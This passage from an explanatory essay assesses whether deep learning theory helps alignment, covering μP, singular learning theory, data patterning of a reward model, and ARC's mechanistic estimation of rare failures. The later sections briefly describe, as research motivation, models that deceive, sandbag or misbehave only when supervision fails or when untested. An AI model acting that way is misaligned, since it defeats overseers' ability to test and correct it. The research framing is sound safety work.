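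These networks leave out most of what makes deep learning interesting, because their features, the things that neurons or groups of neurons respond to, stay as they were at the random start. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) demonstrated this on a small language task. In the kernel limit, the network's internal representations of American cities and states were essentially random, while in a limit that allows features to change, the cities separated from the states.

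The right-hand column leads to the mean-field limit, which several groups worked out around 2018. Theorists describe how the whole population of neurons shifts instead of following each one, much as they would with particles in a gas. The *Mean field sequence*, an introduction by Dmitry Vaintrob and a colleague, gives the theory's most impressive success. Researchers had trained small networks on addition that wraps round, like the clock arithmetic of the polynomial example, and found that grokking was a switch from memorised answers to a general trigonometric method. In a simplified Bayesian version of this task, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel derived that method and the statistical distribution of the trained weights from mean-field theory. They also predicted what fraction of the data the network must be trained on before it switches.

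This is again step 2, and it is closer to what alignment needs. For one toy task, the theory shows whether training will produce the rule or the memorised list. This is still far from a result about language models. Vaintrob considers it meaningless to ask which limit real networks are in, since none is wide enough for the theorems to apply. Some of their behaviours resemble one limit, and some the other.

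### From random networks to μP

For several years, mean-field theory covered only networks with a single hidden layer. A team at Google Brain made it possible to extend the theory to deeper networks through separate work that was also called mean-field theory. Chan traces the connection in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*.

The Google team studied how signals pass through a deep network before any training. A neuron in a very wide layer adds up many random contributions, so its input follows a bell curve, and the team only had to work out how the curves change from layer to layer. In the simplest case, each layer multiplies the variance of the signal by a fixed factor. Over fifty layers, a factor of 1.1 makes the variance 117 times larger, while a factor of 0.9 reduces it to about half of one per cent of its original value. Training goes badly in both cases,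 and the calculation shows how large the starting weights should be to keep the factor close to 1.

Greg Yang, who collaborated with members of that team, extended this analysis from the untrained network to all of training. His method, Tensor Programs, expresses a training run as a long series of matrix multiplications and simple operations on single numbers. A general theorem gives the distribution of every quantity in the run as the width goes to infinity. Yang and Hu used this theorem to classify the ways of scaling starting weights, multipliers and learning rates with width. They proved that every scaling in their family under which the network neither blows up nor stays unchanged during training produces either kernel behaviour or feature learning, but never both. They then identified the scaling in which every layer changes as much as it can without blowing up, called Maximal Update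 Parametrization (μP).

Its practical value is in choosing hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that developers fix before training. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) uses a network of two layers and n neurons to explain why a good learning rate can depend on width. Under the usual scaling, the first training step adds to the output a term that sums n squares, so the term is about 256 at width 256 and about 8,192 at width 8,192. A learning rate that suits the narrow network is therefore too high for the wide one to train properly. μP divides the output layer's learning rate by n, which keeps the term the same size at any width. Lowering the rate for the whole network would leave other layers, such as the one that represents individual words, hardly learning at all.

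Under μP, the best learning rate for a narrow network should also be the best for a wide one, and experiments confirm this. On CIFAR-10, the best rate changed about tenfold between widths 256 and 8,192 under the usual scaling, but stayed the same under μP. Developers can therefore save compute by tuning a small model and copying its settings to a large one.

To tune BERT-large, a language model with 350 million weights, the team tried 256 combinations of settings on a model with 13 million. The whole search took about as much compute as training BERT-large once, and the resulting model outperformed the published version. Training failed when they copied settings across without μP. They also tuned a 6.7-billion-weight version of GPT-3 using a model 168 times smaller, with 7% of the compute used for the main training run. The tuned model did about as well overall as the published GPT-3 model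 of twice its size. This comparison is imperfect because the new model used more precise arithmetic than the original, and the team's own rerun of the original settings mistakenly used a different form of attention, the component that relates words to one another.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much the large AI companies rely on μP. Cerebras, a chip company, trained some of its open Cerebras-GPT models with it, and *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (2024) cites that work. Simon and colleagues concede that the theory doesn't fully explain μP's success. The theorems concern infinitely wide networks, and real networks are far too narrow for them to apply. The small model also has to be wide enough for its best settings to match the large model's, but if it matched the large model in everything else too, nobody would need the large model. *Tensor Programs V* leaves open why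 the best settings already match at widths where the models still differ in other ways.

The order of events supports crediting Tensor Programs with μP, even though one can also derive much of it from a toy model with little mathematics. Practitioners had been guessing large models' settings from small ones for years, with mixed results, and the reliable rule came out of the theory. μP has clearly passed steps 2 and 3, and when a company trains a product with it, it has the kind of use that step 4 describes, but that use is to make training cheaper. Chan himself told a commenter that μP "by itself is not relevant to safety". It also helps least where safety training often takes place. Settings that control regularisation don't transfer, and the method may fall short when developers fine-tune a model on a small dataset.

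### The case for a learning mechanics

In an April 2026 paper, Simon and colleagues present these limits and the hyperparameter rules that came from them as two of five lines of evidence that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging. The other three are simplified networks that theorists can solve exactly, simple empirical laws, and regularities that recur across very different systems.

Deep linear networks, in which every layer only multiplies its input by a matrix, are among those that can be solved exactly. They are too simple to be useful, but under suitable starting conditions they learn the strongest patterns in the data first and the weaker ones later, and ordinary networks often do something similar. Some regularities also recur across different models. For example, image generators with quite different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random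 noise. The internal representations of language models and vision models also seem to grow more alike as the models improve, although the evidence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity. If this holds up, what auditors learn about one model will be more likely to apply to the next.

Scaling laws are the best-known of the empirical laws. Within a family of models, the final loss falls as a power of the amount of data, the number of weights or the amount of compute. With an illustrative exponent of −0.1 for data, ten times as much data would cut the loss by about 21%. Researchers can measure the exponents, but no theory yet reliably predicts them from the data and the architecture. The laws give limited step 2 predictions. Their larger drawback for alignment is that they predict only loss, and no forecast of the loss could have distinguished "get the coin" from "go right".

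Research on the edge of stability bears more directly on inductive bias. The one-weight network described earlier had the loss (4w − 4)², whose slope changes at a constant rate of 32. This rate is the loss's curvature. With a learning rate of η, each step multiplies the distance between w and the right answer by 1 − 32η. At η = 0.01 the factor is 0.68, so w closes in on 1. At η = 0.1 it is −2.2, so w overshoots further every time. This divergence happens whenever the curvature exceeds 2/η. A real network's loss has a different curvature in every direction, and theorists call the largest one the network's sharpness.

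When networks learn by plain gradient descent on the full dataset, the sharpness typically climbs to about 2/η and then hovers there, so developers do not have to keep it well below that value. Theorists have since worked out why it stops rising. Once it passes 2/η, the weights start to oscillate, and the oscillation pushes them towards flatter parts of the loss. For several full-batch learning rules, theorists can now describe the whole course of training on realistic networks as smooth descent with an added penalty on curvature.

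So the learning rate, like the choice between SGD and Adam, steers the network towards some solutions and away from others, and theorists can quantify the learning rate's effect. This account of one part of inductive bias is well confirmed at step 2, and it is the sort of knowledge that the argument for a theory of training requires. However, the account does not yet extend fully to SGD or Adam, and how curvature affects what a network learns is among the open problems that Simon and colleagues list.

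### Chan's review and his second thoughts

Chan reviewed the paper soon after it appeared. He liked it as a survey, but he found its case that there would be some theory stronger than its case that the theory would be broad or useful. He thought most of the work explained facts that people already knew. Engineers he had talked to had not found it useful for large language models, with the notable exception of μP. He also objected that learning mechanics aims too low, because it offers no hope of working out the algorithm inside a particular network, and so provides no tool for auditing one. In an exchange with Vaintrob under *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, he called for much more research on theory, but said that academics had responded to the failure of the classical programme by lowering their ambitions until the results were "uninteresting".

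Three days after the review, he partly retracted it. He had thought μP was the work of one brilliant man, but had since learned that Yang was building on the Google team's studies of untrained networks. So in at least one tradition in deep learning theory, researchers had built on one another's work and made risky predictions that came true.

The retraction matters for judging whether further research of this kind is likely to succeed. A single success by an unusual person is little evidence of what the next theorist will achieve, but a line of work that led step by step to a useful method suggests that others might too. This is still only one line of work, and Chan kept his main reservations. He considers the strong claim, that theory will explain why networks generalise and which features they learn, "far from established", and he sees nothing in the infinite-width work that answers the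 puzzles of 2016 and 2019.

His complaint about ambition is fair if the aim is to audit a particular model, though Simon and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They leave that job to mechanistic interpretability and hope to give its assumptions better theoretical support. Interpretability researchers commonly assume, for example, that a feature corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, and that only a few features are active at once. A theory of training might show when these assumptions hold. Like Soares, Simon and colleagues hope that theory will help regulators. Both hopes are reasonable, but neither has been achieved yet.

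Despite its faults, the kernel limit may be more useful for alignment than μP. The kernel measures how training on one example changes a model's answer to another, so researchers have used it to trace outputs back to the training examples that most influenced them. An auditor who found that a chatbot flattered its users could use it to look for the data responsible. That puts the method at step 3, with an obvious use in alignment, but Simon and colleagues give no case of an auditor relying on it.

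They also cite evidence that the straight-line approximation roughly describes the fine-tuning of language models, even though it fails for training from scratch. Developers do much of their safety training by fine-tuning. If the approximation holds there, they could in principle use the kernel to predict how teaching a model to refuse one request will change its answer to another, before running the training. But the approximation is most reliable when the weights change little, and long reinforcement learning may change them too much.

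## What has singular learning theory delivered for alignment?

Singular learning theory (SLT) starts from the fact that a network's weights can often move a long way without changing what the network does. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory with his students and collaborators over about twenty years, as Daniel Murfet recounted on the AXRP podcast. Since 2023, a small group around Murfet and Jesse Hoogland has tried to turn it into tools for examining trained networks and choosing their training data. This is probably the most sustained attempt so far to apply a mathematical theory of learning to alignment.

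### What makes a network singular

The one-weight network, whose loss was (4w − 4)², has a single best setting, w = 1. If the network instead has two weights and multiplies its input by a and then by b, the loss becomes (4ab − 4)². Every point on the curve ab = 1 then gives zero loss, including a = 1, b = 1 and a = 2, b = ½.

Statisticians call a model regular if different parameter settings always give different functions and every small change to the parameters has a first-order effect on the outputs. All other models, including neural networks, are singular. Classical statistics often assumes regularity, and Wang and Murfet (2026) say in *Patterning* that this is why deep learning needs new tools.

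The learning coefficient, λ, measures how tightly the data pin down a solution. Take all the nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's own loss, and find their volume. Then halve ε and find the volume again. In the limit of small ε,

λ = −log₂(volume after halving ÷ volume before)

For the one-weight network, the settings with a loss below ε fill an interval of length √ε/2. Halving ε multiplies that length by about 0.71, so λ = ½. The two-weight network also has λ = ½, because only movement across the curve raises the loss. A regular model with two weights would have λ = 1. A direction in which the loss rises as the fourth power of the distance adds ¼ to λ instead of ½. The local learning coefficient (LLC) is λ measured around the solution that training has reached.

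Some older theories can also handle redundant weights. VC dimension, for example, ignores duplicate weight settings. But unlike VC dimension, the LLC can differ between a network that has learned a rule and one that has memorised random labels.

### Why the preferred solution can switch suddenly

The free energy of a region of settings, F, is minus the logarithm of the probability that a Bayesian learner gives it, up to a constant shared by all regions, so the learner prefers the region with the lowest F. Watanabe proved that, to leading order,

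F ≈ nL + λ log n

where n is the number of training examples and L is the solution's average loss. The first term penalises errors and the second penalises complexity. The odds formula for the simple wrong solution and the complex right one is the difference between two such free energies.

Suppose solution A is simple but crude (L = 0.02, λ = 5), and solution B is more accurate but complex (L = 0.01, λ = 50).

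| Examples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 54.5 | 355.4 | A |
| 10,000 | 246.1 | 560.5 | A |
| 48,600 | about 1,026 | about 1,026 | neither |
| 100,000 | 2,058 | 1,576 | B |

The switch is abrupt. The odds go from about 8,700 to 1 in favour of A a thousand examples before the crossing point to about the same in favour of B a thousand examples after it, although neither solution has changed and the dataset has grown by only 4%. Water freezes for a similar reason. Ice has the lower free energy below 0°C, so a tiny change in temperature around that point decides which form is stable. This is why SLT researchers call such a switch a phase transition.

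The leading terms may not determine when, or whether, a real network switches from A to B. The full formula also contains −(m − 1) log log n, where m is a second measure of the solution's geometry, and a remainder that stays bounded as n grows. The log log term hardly matters, since log log n is only about 2.4 at the crossing point. But the remainder depends on the learner's starting beliefs and on how steep the loss is in each direction, so it can be large for a large network. If it favoured A by 100 in this example, the switch would come at about 59,500 examples. If it favoured B by 500, B would be ahead from the start and there would be no switch. The formula therefore predicts the direction of a transition better than its timing.

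At the scale of language models, the first term dominates. If each of 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) counted as a separate example, an advantage of one million in λ would make up for a disadvantage of only 0.000003 in loss. A simple wrong solution could then be favored over the right one only where the data barely distinguish the two. Many of the cases that worry alignment researchers are of this kind, such as the coin that always lies at the right-hand end.

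### From Bayesian learning to SGD

*Towards Developmental Interpretability*, a post from July 2023, proposed to understand networks by studying the transitions they undergo in training. Evaluators would learn when to examine a model and which of its weights had changed. Ideally, developers could stop a training run if they saw something like deceptiveness begin to form. The post also listed ways the plan could fail. Few important structures might form in transitions, or transitions might be too common to sort. Each transition might involve most of the network, or the separate findings might never explain the whole network.

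The plan rested on a conjecture that most of the sudden changes people see during training are phase transitions in SLT's sense. This is far from obvious, because a Bayesian learner's beliefs are spread over many settings, whereas an SGD run is a single point moving through them. Physics has no phase transitions for a single particle, a point acknowledged in the post. Murfet distinguishes two kinds of transition in a passage quoted in *Singular learning theory and bridging from ML to brain emulations*. In a Bayesian transition, belief shifts between regions at some critical number of examples, while in a dynamical transition, the loss of a training run falls along a backwards S-shaped curve. He doubts that researchers have an agreed definition of the dynamical kind.

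According to the 2023 post, the two kinds have a common cause in the shape of the loss. A reviewer of the post found the theory attractive but thought it was missing two pieces. The first was this relation between the two kinds. Exact Bayesian inference is computationally intractable, so a theory of it must be connected to a procedure that a computer can carry out. The second was an account of what distinguishes neural networks from other singular models. The reviewer thought that with both pieces, SLT would become the theory for understanding deep learning.

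Hoogland, Murfet and others tested the conjecture through Timaeus, a research organisation launched in October 2023. Timaeus began with two doubts: whether anyone could estimate SLT's quantities in realistic networks, and whether structure really forms in phase transitions. After four months, Timaeus reported that changes in the LLC had revealed transitions hidden from the ordinary loss curve, in a language model with 3 million weights and in a transformer with 50,000 weights trained on linear regression. The language model first learned pairs of tokens, then longer phrases, then attention heads that look back one token, and finally induction heads. (An attention head is a component that moves information between positions in a text.)

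But some of these transitions were slow when measured in training steps, so Timaeus began calling them "developmental stages". The new name was sensible, but it weakens the original analogy. Slow transitions also make it harder to assess whether a run could be stopped in time, since an auditor may have to recognise a gradual change while it is still happening.

Another difficulty is that SLT describes a Bayesian learner, whose conclusions depend only on the architecture, the data and the prior. In practice, Adam and plain gradient descent can reach different solutions from the same data, and so can different learning rates. Even if SLT is right about the part of inductive bias that comes from the shape of the loss, it must be missing the part that comes from the learning rule.

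Wang and Murfet still call the match between SGD and Bayesian learning a hypothesis. They cite earlier evidence for it and add their own experiments, in which interventions derived from the Bayesian theory changed what SGD learned. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes the validation of developmental interpretability as preliminary.

### Measuring the coefficient

Nobody can compute a volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions, so researchers estimate the LLC by sampling. They start at the trained weights and run a version of SGD that adds random noise to each step and pulls the weights back towards the start. The estimate is

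nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at the starting point)

where β controls how strongly the sampler avoids high losses. If the solution has a lot of slack, the sampler can wander without raising the loss much, and the estimate is low.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give a formula that shows what this counts when the loss is shaped like a smooth bowl. A direction with curvature μ adds

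½ × sμ ÷ (1 + sμ)

where s depends on the sampler's settings. Steep directions add nearly ½ each, and flat ones add almost nothing.

The estimate can depend heavily on s. For a network with 10 directions where sμ is 100 and 1,000 where it is 0.01, the estimate is 9.9, and half of that comes from the nearly flat directions. If s is ten thousand times larger, the estimate is about 500. The true coefficient, which is defined in the limit, is 505. Ji and colleagues found that the curvatures in a real language model were spread out with no gap between steep and flat, so the estimate kept rising as they increased s.

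In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that nobody knows the true LLC of a transformer, and that the estimation method assumes the network is at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely midway through training. They argue that the estimates are probably in the right order even if their values are wrong. Timaeus also reports accurate estimates for deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, where theorists can calculate the exact LLC.

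The ranking of networks can also change with s. A network with 30 steep directions and no others would score about 15 at both settings. That is higher than the imaginary network's score of 9.9 at one setting, but far lower than its score of 500 at the other. The case for the estimator therefore depends on whether its estimates agree with other evidence.

Local learning coefficients (LLCs) can distinguish the functions of attention heads in small models. Wang and colleagues studied the 3-million-weight language model, which has two layers of eight attention heads. They estimated a "refined" LLC for each head by letting the sampler vary only that head's weights, and they repeated this throughout training. Heads with the same function had similar curves, so automatically grouping the curves by shape recovered the types of head that other methods had identified. In the second layer, heads with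 high values had memorised more multigrams, which are common sequences of three or four tokens, possibly with gaps. Heads with low values followed simple rules such as induction.

Wang and colleagues also refined the LLC by changing the data used to compute it. The two induction heads had almost the same LLC on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher LLC on code. They predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. When they disabled each head, the examples on which the model's performance dropped most supported the prediction.

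The same method led Wang and colleagues to a previously undescribed circuit. They measured the heads on text generated by a one-layer network, which can predict only simple multigrams. Midway through training, the first-layer multigram heads began to lose information about multigrams. They suspected that these heads had switched from working alone to supporting heads in the second layer. To test this, they altered only what the first-layer heads passed to a second-layer head that matches brackets. The alteration began to hurt the prediction of nested brackets at about the time the hypothesis implied. The theory's measurements clearly led to this discovery, though standard interpretability tools had to confirm it and the network is tiny by current standards.

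In its report on 2024, Timaeus said it had scaled these techniques to models with billions of weights, and that a few hundred samples were often enough for consistent readings. Its rule of thumb was that anyone who could train a model could also sample around it. This removed a serious worry that the techniques would be impractical on large models. But consistent readings may still be wrong, and nobody had checked them at this scale against a mechanism that researchers had identified independently.

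Ji and colleagues, at the University of California, Los Angeles, did so in November 2026 with Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion weights. They studied how it predicts the right closing bracket in nested strings. Using interventions alone, they identified 26 of the model's 144 components (its attention heads and the blocks between them) as responsible for these predictions. They then found that the usual sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions. Pulling the weights back strongly enough to prevent this left the samples with no information about the loss, so they restricted the samples to weight settings that preserved the predictions.

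With this correction, the estimates ranked the 144 components in much the same order as switching each one off did, with a rank correlation of 0.64 (1 is perfect agreement). On brackets in natural text the correlation was only 0.16, though the circuit for that setting had not been identified. Inside the restricted region, nearly all of the estimate came from ordinary curvature, which statisticians could measure long before SLT. The first correction to the curvature term was about 0.03% of the total at one typical setting. But the unrestricted sampler tracked the model as it learned to represent the distance to the last unclosed bracket, which none of the restricted measurements did. The unrestricted sampler seems to detect something real at this scale, but it isn't clear that this is the LLC.

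### Choosing data to build a structure

If geometry reflects structure, the next step is to find out which data produced it. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, borrowed an idea from physics. A material's magnetic susceptibility is how much its magnetisation responds to a small external field. A network's susceptibility, χ, is how much some measured property φ would respond to a small change in the training data. For a single training example it is

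χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

where ℓ is the loss on that example, L is the average loss, and the covariance is taken over sampled settings around the trained network. Suppose that φ is the loss on some behaviour of interest, and that settings which do badly on the example also tend to do badly on the behaviour. Then χ is negative, and giving the example more weight should improve the behaviour. Researchers can estimate this for every example without retraining.

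Baker and colleagues used the slack of each attention head as φ, in the same 3-million-weight model. The pattern of responses separated the induction heads from the multigram heads. A single response that the heads shared accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second, so the differences between heads had to come from the small remainder. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) extended the method to Pythia-14M, with 14 million weights, and sorted 780,000 tokens in context into 510 interpretable clusters, such as the starts of sentences and pieces of mathematical notation. According to Wang and Murfet, half of the clusters matched features that sparse autoencoders had found in a model five times larger. This agreement is encouraging because sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into many features, few of them active at once, have no connection with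 SLT.

The same covariance can measure how much a training example influences a network's predictions. In stagewise data attribution, researchers repeat the calculation at different points in training, because an example that helps early may be useless or harmful later.

To first order, a small change in the data, dh, changes the measured properties by dμ = χ dh. Patterning, which Wang and Murfet introduced in January 2026, inverts this relation to find the smallest change in the data that would produce a chosen dμ.

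They first used this to control the induction circuit in the 3-million-weight model. They multiplied the training weight of the relevant tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models at each level. At 0, induction heads hardly formed. At 4, they formed earlier, and the models often had three instead of the usual one or two. This confirms a prediction, but not a very risky one, because someone without any theory might have guessed that repeated phrases teach a network to continue repeated phrases.

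The second experiment is closer to goal misgeneralisation. Small transformers were trained to classify whether strings of parentheses were properly nested. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but are not properly nested. As a result, checking the nesting and comparing the counts both gave perfect answers on the training data. Without intervention, most networks learned to compare the counts. On the omitted strings, their accuracy averaged 31%.

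Wang and Murfet measured which training examples would raise the LLC of each solution, and built two modified datasets from them. Both rules gave the same answers on all the added strings. For each dataset they trained 100 networks:

| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| With "almost nested" strings | 0.4% |
| With "almost equal" strings | 49.7% |

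The added strings contained no information about which rule was right, yet they changed which rule the networks learned. The direction of the effect would have been hard to guess without the measurements. This is a step 2 result about inductive bias itself, and it is better evidence that the Bayesian theory has some bearing on SGD than any formula is.

The "almost equal" strings produced the intended result, but through a different mechanism than expected. They should have made the counting solution more complex. Instead, they lowered the LLC of both solutions, and lowered it more for nesting. Wang and Murfet think this may be because the theory covers only very small changes to the data.

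### A reward model that cares less about length

Chatbot developers often train a reward model on pairs of answers that people have compared, and then train the chatbot to score well with it. People choose the longer answer in 56–63% of pairs in open datasets, and reward models exaggerate this slight preference into a strong one. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) used patterning to reduce this bias in a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with 9 billion weights. This was the first use of patterning outside small models and artificial tasks.

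Wang and colleagues measured the bias with RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model prefers a correct answer to an incorrect one. The correct answer is longer or more elaborately formatted in the Easy part, the incorrect answer is in the Hard part, and the styles match in the Normal part. They calculated how each of 74,508 training pairs affected the loss on these parts, then reweighted the pairs and retrained the model, aiming to raise the loss on Easy and lower it on Hard. In a second version, they set separate targets for five subject areas. RewardBench 2 is a separate test of general quality.

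| Accuracy (%) | Original data | Three targets | Fifteen targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

With three targets, the gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17. The model relied less on style, as intended, but it did not get better at judging content, since accuracy on Normal hardly changed. Weighting the pairs by length instead worked much worse, which suggests that the susceptibilities carried information beyond length.

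Patterning had one bad side effect. Accuracy fell from 96% to 52% on the Easy part of the RM-Bench questions that sound alarming but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. On these questions, a good reward model prefers a helpful answer to a refusal. Because patterning gives every training pair its own weight, Wang and colleagues could look for the cause. They found that it had sharply reduced the weight of 2,112 pairs in which people had rejected a short refusal in favour of a much longer answer. Restoring those weights removed about two-thirds of the damage without reducing the gain on Hard. An auditor would find this kind of diagnosis useful even if patterning were no better than its rivals at removing the bias.

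Patterning isn't clearly better than other methods. It gained 14.2 points on Hard, but estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia's B200 chips. SteerRM, a method based on sparse autoencoders, gained up to 13.2 points with a different reward model and needs no training. The weights from patterning also improved Gemma models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, by 16.0 and 13.6 points, but they improved Llama 3.1 8B, from another family, by only 2.8. Developers with enough data can do far better by conventional means. A model trained on 40 million pairs scores 93.5% on Hard.

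The link to the theory is also looser than in the small experiments. The calculation is valid for very small changes in the data, but these changes were large. Wang and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers in pairs that received negative weights, which were about 5% of the pairs in the first version and 18% in the second. They say the direction of the change came from the theory, but the change's success at this strength is an empirical finding. The test scores may also slightly overstate how well the method works, because the researchers used RM-Bench both to define the targets and to measure the results, and consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings.

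### Use by developers

In early 2025 Timaeus hoped to demonstrate concrete safety improvements for frontier models within six to twelve months. It had two projects with the UK AI Security Institute, one on whether memorised test answers could be distinguished from real ability using SLT, and the other on how far a thief could compress a model's weights to smuggle them out.

In 2026 Hoogland, Murfet and others from Timaeus joined researchers from the institute to found a larger nonprofit, Resolution. Resolution said in its launch announcement that no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet affected how deep learning works at frontier scale. Its founders had good reason to mention any frontier developer that used their methods, so probably no frontier developer was using them.

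On the five-step scale, SLT has reached step 2 several times in small networks. It has also narrowly reached step 3, because Timaeus publishes software for estimating the LLC and the Los Angeles team, which is outside the original group, has used the estimator, although it had to modify the sampling first. The reward-model work is the kind of technique step 4 describes, and developers could try it now, but it won't count as step 4 until someone uses it on a deployed model.

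Step 5 is further off because patterning needs a measurable description of the behaviour to encourage or avoid, which better sampling would not provide. Wang and Murfet could compare networks that counted with networks that checked nesting, and the reward-model experiment had a benchmark for bias towards length. Nobody has a comparable benchmark for a model that behaves well in every test and badly afterwards. Resolution's founders accept a version of this limit. They expect SLT to show when and how to intervene in training, but look to other research, such as methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, to determine what the intervention should aim for.

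## Can a network's behaviour be predicted from its weights instead of by running it?

Patterning works only on behaviour that someone can measure, and tests cannot measure what a model would do in situations too rare to appear in them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, hopes to calculate this behaviour instead. Paul Christiano, who returned to run ARC in 2026, describes its plan in *Returning to ARC* (2026). Researchers would explain why a network does well in training in terms of its own computations (a mechanistic explanation), then use that explanation to predict how the network will behave on other inputs. They would build that prediction into the loss, so that training could reduce the chance of bad behaviour that had never occurred.

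### Why sampling is not enough

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) starts from a scheme in which developers build a detector that returns 1 if a model's output is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. They then train the model to lower the detector's average, which is the probability of catastrophe. The usual way to estimate this average is sampling, which means running the model on many random inputs and counting the catastrophes. But if a catastrophe happens once in a billion inputs, a million runs will almost certainly miss it, and training will have nothing to correct. Such rare failures matter because, as the Alignment Project research fund argues, a system that intended to subvert supervision might misbehave only in the few cases where supervision was bound to fail.

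Knowing how the model works could greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose the detector returns 1 only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of catastrophe is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find one case, but about three million are enough to roughly estimate each condition's probability separately. This calculation requires the conditions to be independent. If one hidden cause produced all three together, the true probability would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times the estimate. Deception by the model could be such a cause. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by one of ARC's researchers, therefore calls for a way of breaking a model into simple pieces that cannot "conspire against you".

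ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that a model behaves on untested inputs as it does on tested ones. Suppose a model takes 20-bit inputs, of which there are about a million, and a crude analysis suggests that its average output is 0. Someone tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an average of 1. A mechanistic estimate would keep 0 for the untested inputs until there was an explanation of why the output was 1, giving an average of 100/1,048,576, or about 0.0001. For most models this would be unreasonable and sampling would be right. The rule makes more sense for a model that may be behaving well only because it is being tested.

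The explanation could be as large as the network and mean nothing to a person, as long as an algorithm can use it. In a reply to a reader, Christiano describes a chess program that sometimes deliberately plays badly. ARC's method would never report that the program wasn't trying, but it would estimate a lower chance of winning in those games.

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every network has a fairly short explanation that lets a mechanistic estimator do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation. If an estimator can match sampling on every network, ARC expects it to do much better than sampling on trained ones, because they have more structure to exploit.

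### One layer by hand

The simplest mechanistic estimate uses only the mean and variance of a layer's inputs. Suppose a neuron has two independent inputs, each following a bell curve with mean 1 and variance 1, and its randomly chosen weights are 3 and −4. It computes z = 3x₁ − 4x₂, then outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, an operation called ReLU. The mean of z is 3 − 4 = −1. Its variance is 3² + 4² = 25, so its standard deviation is 5.

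Putting the average input through the neuron would give 0, which is too low because z is often positive. For a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average output is

μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area to its left. Here that is −1 × 0.421 + 5 × 0.391 = 1.534.

The output has a standard deviation of about 2.57, so averaging over N random runs gives a typical error of 2.57/√N. The error is 0.26 after 100 runs, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 66,000 runs. The formula gives the exact average in a few steps, and repeating it for each neuron gives the average output of the whole layer.

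The next layer is harder to predict because its inputs are no longer independent. In an extreme case, a second neuron has the opposite weights, −3 and 4, and a neuron in the next layer subtracts the second output from the first. The difference is z again, with a variance of 25, so the average after ReLU is still 1.534. Treating the two outputs as independent would mean adding their variances, 6.6 and 10.6, which gives an average of 1.20. The correct calculation also needs their covariance, −3.9.

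Such coincidences are rare in a wide layer with random weights. The covariance between two different neurons is typically about 1/√n, where n is the width, so wide random networks are the easiest place to start.

### Beating sampling on random networks

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, extend the calculation to whole networks. Means and covariances are the first two in a series of quantities called cumulants, and the higher ones measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. The method starts from the cumulants of the inputs and computes those of each layer in turn, up to a chosen order K, without ever running the network. The Google Brain team whose work led to μP also tracked bell curves from layer to layer, but they averaged over all possible random weights, whereas ARC's method uses the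 weights of one particular network, as an auditor would have to.

Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks of fixed depth and a high enough required accuracy, their best method needs less computation than sampling by a factor of n, ignoring constants. The theorem covers polynomial neurons rather than ReLU, so they tested ReLU networks experimentally. With computation counted in arithmetic operations, the best versions of the method beat sampling at width 256 by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the versions with K = 4 did worse than sampling. The method also often did worse in elapsed time, because nobody had optimised the code.

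The results for rare events are closer to what ARC needs. Wu and colleagues estimated how often a value inside a network with four hidden layers would exceed 3, using about as much computation as 5,695 random runs. Sampling with that much computation gives almost no information about probabilities well below 1 in 5,695, but the new method's relative error was under 30% for probabilities of around 1 in 570,000.

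They also carried out the last part of ARC's plan on a toy scale by training a network on such estimates. A network of width 8 learned to imitate a random network of width 16 without either network being run on any examples. Ordinary SGD was slightly more efficient.

Depth remains a problem. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is the width, so a deep network must also be wide to keep this bound small. In 2026 ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd offered $100,000 in prizes for better methods. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the networks in the first phase were 256 wide and 32 deep, a ratio of 1/8. Those in the second were 1,024 wide and 16 deep, a ratio of 1/64, which matches the paper's four-layer networks. The second phase was therefore easier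 by this measure. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo reports a squared error of about 2 × 10⁻⁸ in the second phase, using third-order cumulants and a quarter of the permitted computation. The full allowance would have allowed only about 65,000 runs on random inputs, which would leave a far larger error. This entry ranked about tenth at the time.

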